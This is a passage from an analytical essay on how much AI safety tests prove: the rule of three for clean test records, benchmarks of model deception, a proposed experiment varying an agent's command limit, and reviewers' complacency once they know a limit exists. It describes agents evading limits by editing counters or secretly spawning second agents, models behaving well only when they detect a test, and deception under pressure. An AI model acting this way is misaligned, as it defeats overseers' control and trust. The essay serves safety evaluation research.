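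Inability arguments are easiest to make for weak systems. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) could still write that AI systems were "too limited" to threaten humanity's survival. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, but not for long. By August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) had reworked a safety case that relied on inability, and said there were strong reasons to drop the inability argument. Many of the objections "would be fatal for an inability argument alone", but they were less damaging to a safety case that also relied on control.

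*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that control arguments will eventually fail too, because they also assume that a system's abilities stay below some threshold. This is plausible for manipulation, because a more persuasive system can defeat a human reviewer, but less convincing for a weak motor, because a smarter robot still can't press harder than its motor allows.

### What a clean test record proves

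Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence:

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). It assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kaur (2026) applies it to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and points out that test questions often come in families of similar wording. If each family has 25 questions and the correlation between results within a family is 0.1, the tests carry about 29 percent as much information as the same number of independent tests. The last column uses this approximation.

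| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in a million uses | Rate if the tests come in families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 520 | 0.6% | 6,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 0.1% |

The number of tests in the middle row matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. 100 tests without a failure may be enough for an agent that files receipts, because people can correct its mistakes, but even 10,000 would be far too few for a system that could start a pandemic.

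Running each prompt only a few times can make a model look safer than it is. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each model, and 81.7 percent of the prompt-model pairs produced no failure. But a prompt that causes a failure one time in five still has a 51 percent chance of causing none in three runs.

The rule of three doesn't hold when the system adapts. An agent that keeps notes might discover a weak point in its barrier during the hundredth test and use it in the next session, which would change its failure rate. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and decide to behave. All 10,000 results would then depend on that one decision, and might be little better evidence of its conduct elsewhere than a single test. Developers may also have already adjusted the system to pass, as *Zero-failure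 testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns. For agents that act in many steps, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that a record with no failures bounds the risk of a whole campaign only under some assumption about the losses that failures cause.

Attackers who test a barrier learn from each attempt, so their attempts aren't independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. One trial can still be informative. Suppose a red team would break out of a weak sandbox 90 percent of the time and a strong one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the sandbox is weak fall by a factor of nine, so a probability of 50 percent would drop to 10 percent. If a second, independent team also fails, it drops to about 1 percent. An auditor can estimate the 90 percent figure by giving red teams a sandbox with a known flaw. Kaur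 finds that laboratories almost never report this kind of figure for their tests of models.

### Do weaker models behave better?

If limiting ability made systems more honest, weaker models should deceive less than stronger ones. Two studies found opposite trends. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressured 27 models to say things they didn't believe and found that those trained with more compute tended to be less honest, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (−1 would mean that honesty fell with every increase in compute). *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) used ordinary prompts without such pressure and found that larger open models tended to deceive less. Among newer versions, Qwen3 scored as less deceptive than Qwen2.5, but GPT-4.1 scored as more deceptive than GPT-4o.

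The pressure may explain part of the difference, since a stronger model may be better at recognising what a user wants to hear. In both studies, the models also differed in training, so neither study isolates the effect of ability.

More recent results suggest that training and the type of task matter a great deal. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on two kinds of deception in software work, with 120 responses of each kind per model. Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in 4 responses of the first kind and none of the second, while GPT-5.5 deceived in 3 and 53. By the rule of three, a model that never deceives in 120 responses could still have a deception rate as high as 2.5 percent. The true upper bound is probably higher because the 120 responses cover only 60 tasks, each in Chinese and English. In the long simulated interactions of *LH-Deception* (2025), the share of deceptive exchanges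 ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for a version of DeepSeek V3. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models became more honest when they reasoned for longer.

In most of the available comparisons, stronger models resist manipulation and misuse better than weaker ones. GPT-6 Astra resisted more planted instructions than its predecessor, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, weaker models wrote insecure code that Claude 3 Opus refused to write. These models differed in their safety training, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of ability.

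A more honest model can also be less reliable. In *The MASK Benchmark*, models with more compute were more accurate even though they lied more under pressure. Suppose a weak model answers 100 questions, getting 30 wrong out of ignorance and lying in 5, while a stronger one gets 10 wrong out of ignorance and lies in 15. The weak model is more honest, but its user receives 35 false answers instead of 25. The lies may still be more dangerous than the mistakes if they occur where the stakes are highest. A weak model may also do less damage because it can't carry out a complicated attack, but that doesn't make it more reliable at ordinary work such as bookkeeping.

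### The missing experiment

To find out what a limit does, researchers would have to vary the limit and keep the model the same. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) comes close. It withholds pieces of critical evidence from an agent and records how many have to be missing before the agent does something unsafe. It covers 300 pairs of tasks, separates failures that occur even with full evidence from those that appear only when evidence is missing, and scores legitimate completion separately. But it withholds information that the agent needs to act safely, so it doesn't test limits meant to prevent harm.

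A fuller experiment could resemble a dose-response study, in which doctors give patients different doses of the same drug. Researchers could have one agent repair software on a sealed copy of a shop's systems and vary only the number of commands it may run per task. They would assign the limits to tasks at random and measure four things: harm, useful work, attempts to get around the limit, and the agent's behavior after they remove the limit. Openly asking for more commands shouldn't count as an attempt, but editing the counter or secretly starting a second agent should. The figures below are invented and show results for 1,000 tasks at each limit.

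| Commands allowed | Tasks completed | Harmful acts | Harmful acts per 1,000 completed tasks | Attempts to get around the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 900 | 18 | 20 | – |
| 100 | 880 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 30 | 600 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 200 | 4 | 20 | 150 |

In this example, a limit of 100 commands more than halves the harm and barely affects the work. A limit of 10 results in the fewest harmful acts, but only because the agent gets so little done. To get the same number of repairs, a company would have to assign more tasks, which would result in as much harm as having no limit. The tightest limit also leads to the most attempts to get around it.

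The researchers could also separate the limit's physical effect from its effect on behaviour. They would tell some agents about a limit without enforcing it and enforce it on others without telling them. If the announcement alone increases harm, for example because agents skip their tests to save commands, enforcing the limit without announcing it might avoid that harm.

To support the view that limits are safety features, a test would have to show that harm per completed task fell, that attempts to get around the limit stayed rare as it tightened, and that the agent behaved no worse after the limit was lifted than an agent that never had one. Sceptics would gain support if harm fell only in proportion to the amount of work done, or if it jumped once the limit was lifted. If the agent behaved the same after the limit was lifted as one that never had a limit, the limit might have prevented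 harm without making the agent more trustworthy, and the firm could rely on the agent only while the limit was in place.

The experiment would have to be large. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 independent trials per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. Testing four levels would therefore take nearly 15,000 trials, and 1,000 per level would be too few for firm conclusions. Testers could start with minor harms that happen more often, such as deleting the wrong file, but they would then have to show that these predict the serious ones.

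Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. The AISI runs with internet access had no comparison group with a network barrier, and the thinking-time experiments varied one limit but mostly measured accuracy or resistance to attack. A second team should also repeat any such study. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited independent verification of its central claim.

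### How people respond to limits

A limit can also change how carefully people supervise a system. Ideally, a visible limit lets staff check less where it protects them and keep checking everywhere else. If a clerk knows that an agent can't make payments over $500, she can stop looking for larger ones and spend that time examining invoices.

People may become less careful overall when they know a limit is in place. In a study of Munich taxis, drivers with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as drivers without them, apparently because they drove less carefully. The study is only an analogy, but reviewers of AI systems might respond similarly to a sandbox or a payment cap. A test of the agent alone would miss this change in the reviewers' behavior, so it can overstate the limit's benefit.

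Suppose suppliers on the approved list send ten false invoices a month for $400 each, and reviewers normally catch six. The company loses $1,600 a month. If the reviewers hear about the payment cap, relax and catch only three, it loses $2,800. Even a cap that works perfectly then has to prevent more than $1,200 a month in other losses to be worthwhile.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists a related objection to its own safety case, namely that continued use of agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. It concludes that more evidence can't resolve this. A company may be unable to predict the changes, but it can at least measure them as they occur. It could tell half of its reviewers about the cap, plant false invoices above and below $500, and compare how many each group catches. Anthropic's experiment with planted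 commands measured carelessness in a similar way, but it didn't test whether knowing about a limit made people more careless.

If the informed reviewers miss more of the small false invoices, the company could change what it tells them. Telling them "the agent can't pay more than $500 at a time, but it can't tell whether an invoice is genuine" might direct their attention better than telling them "the agent has a safety limit". The company would have to repeat the test after a few months, because people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.
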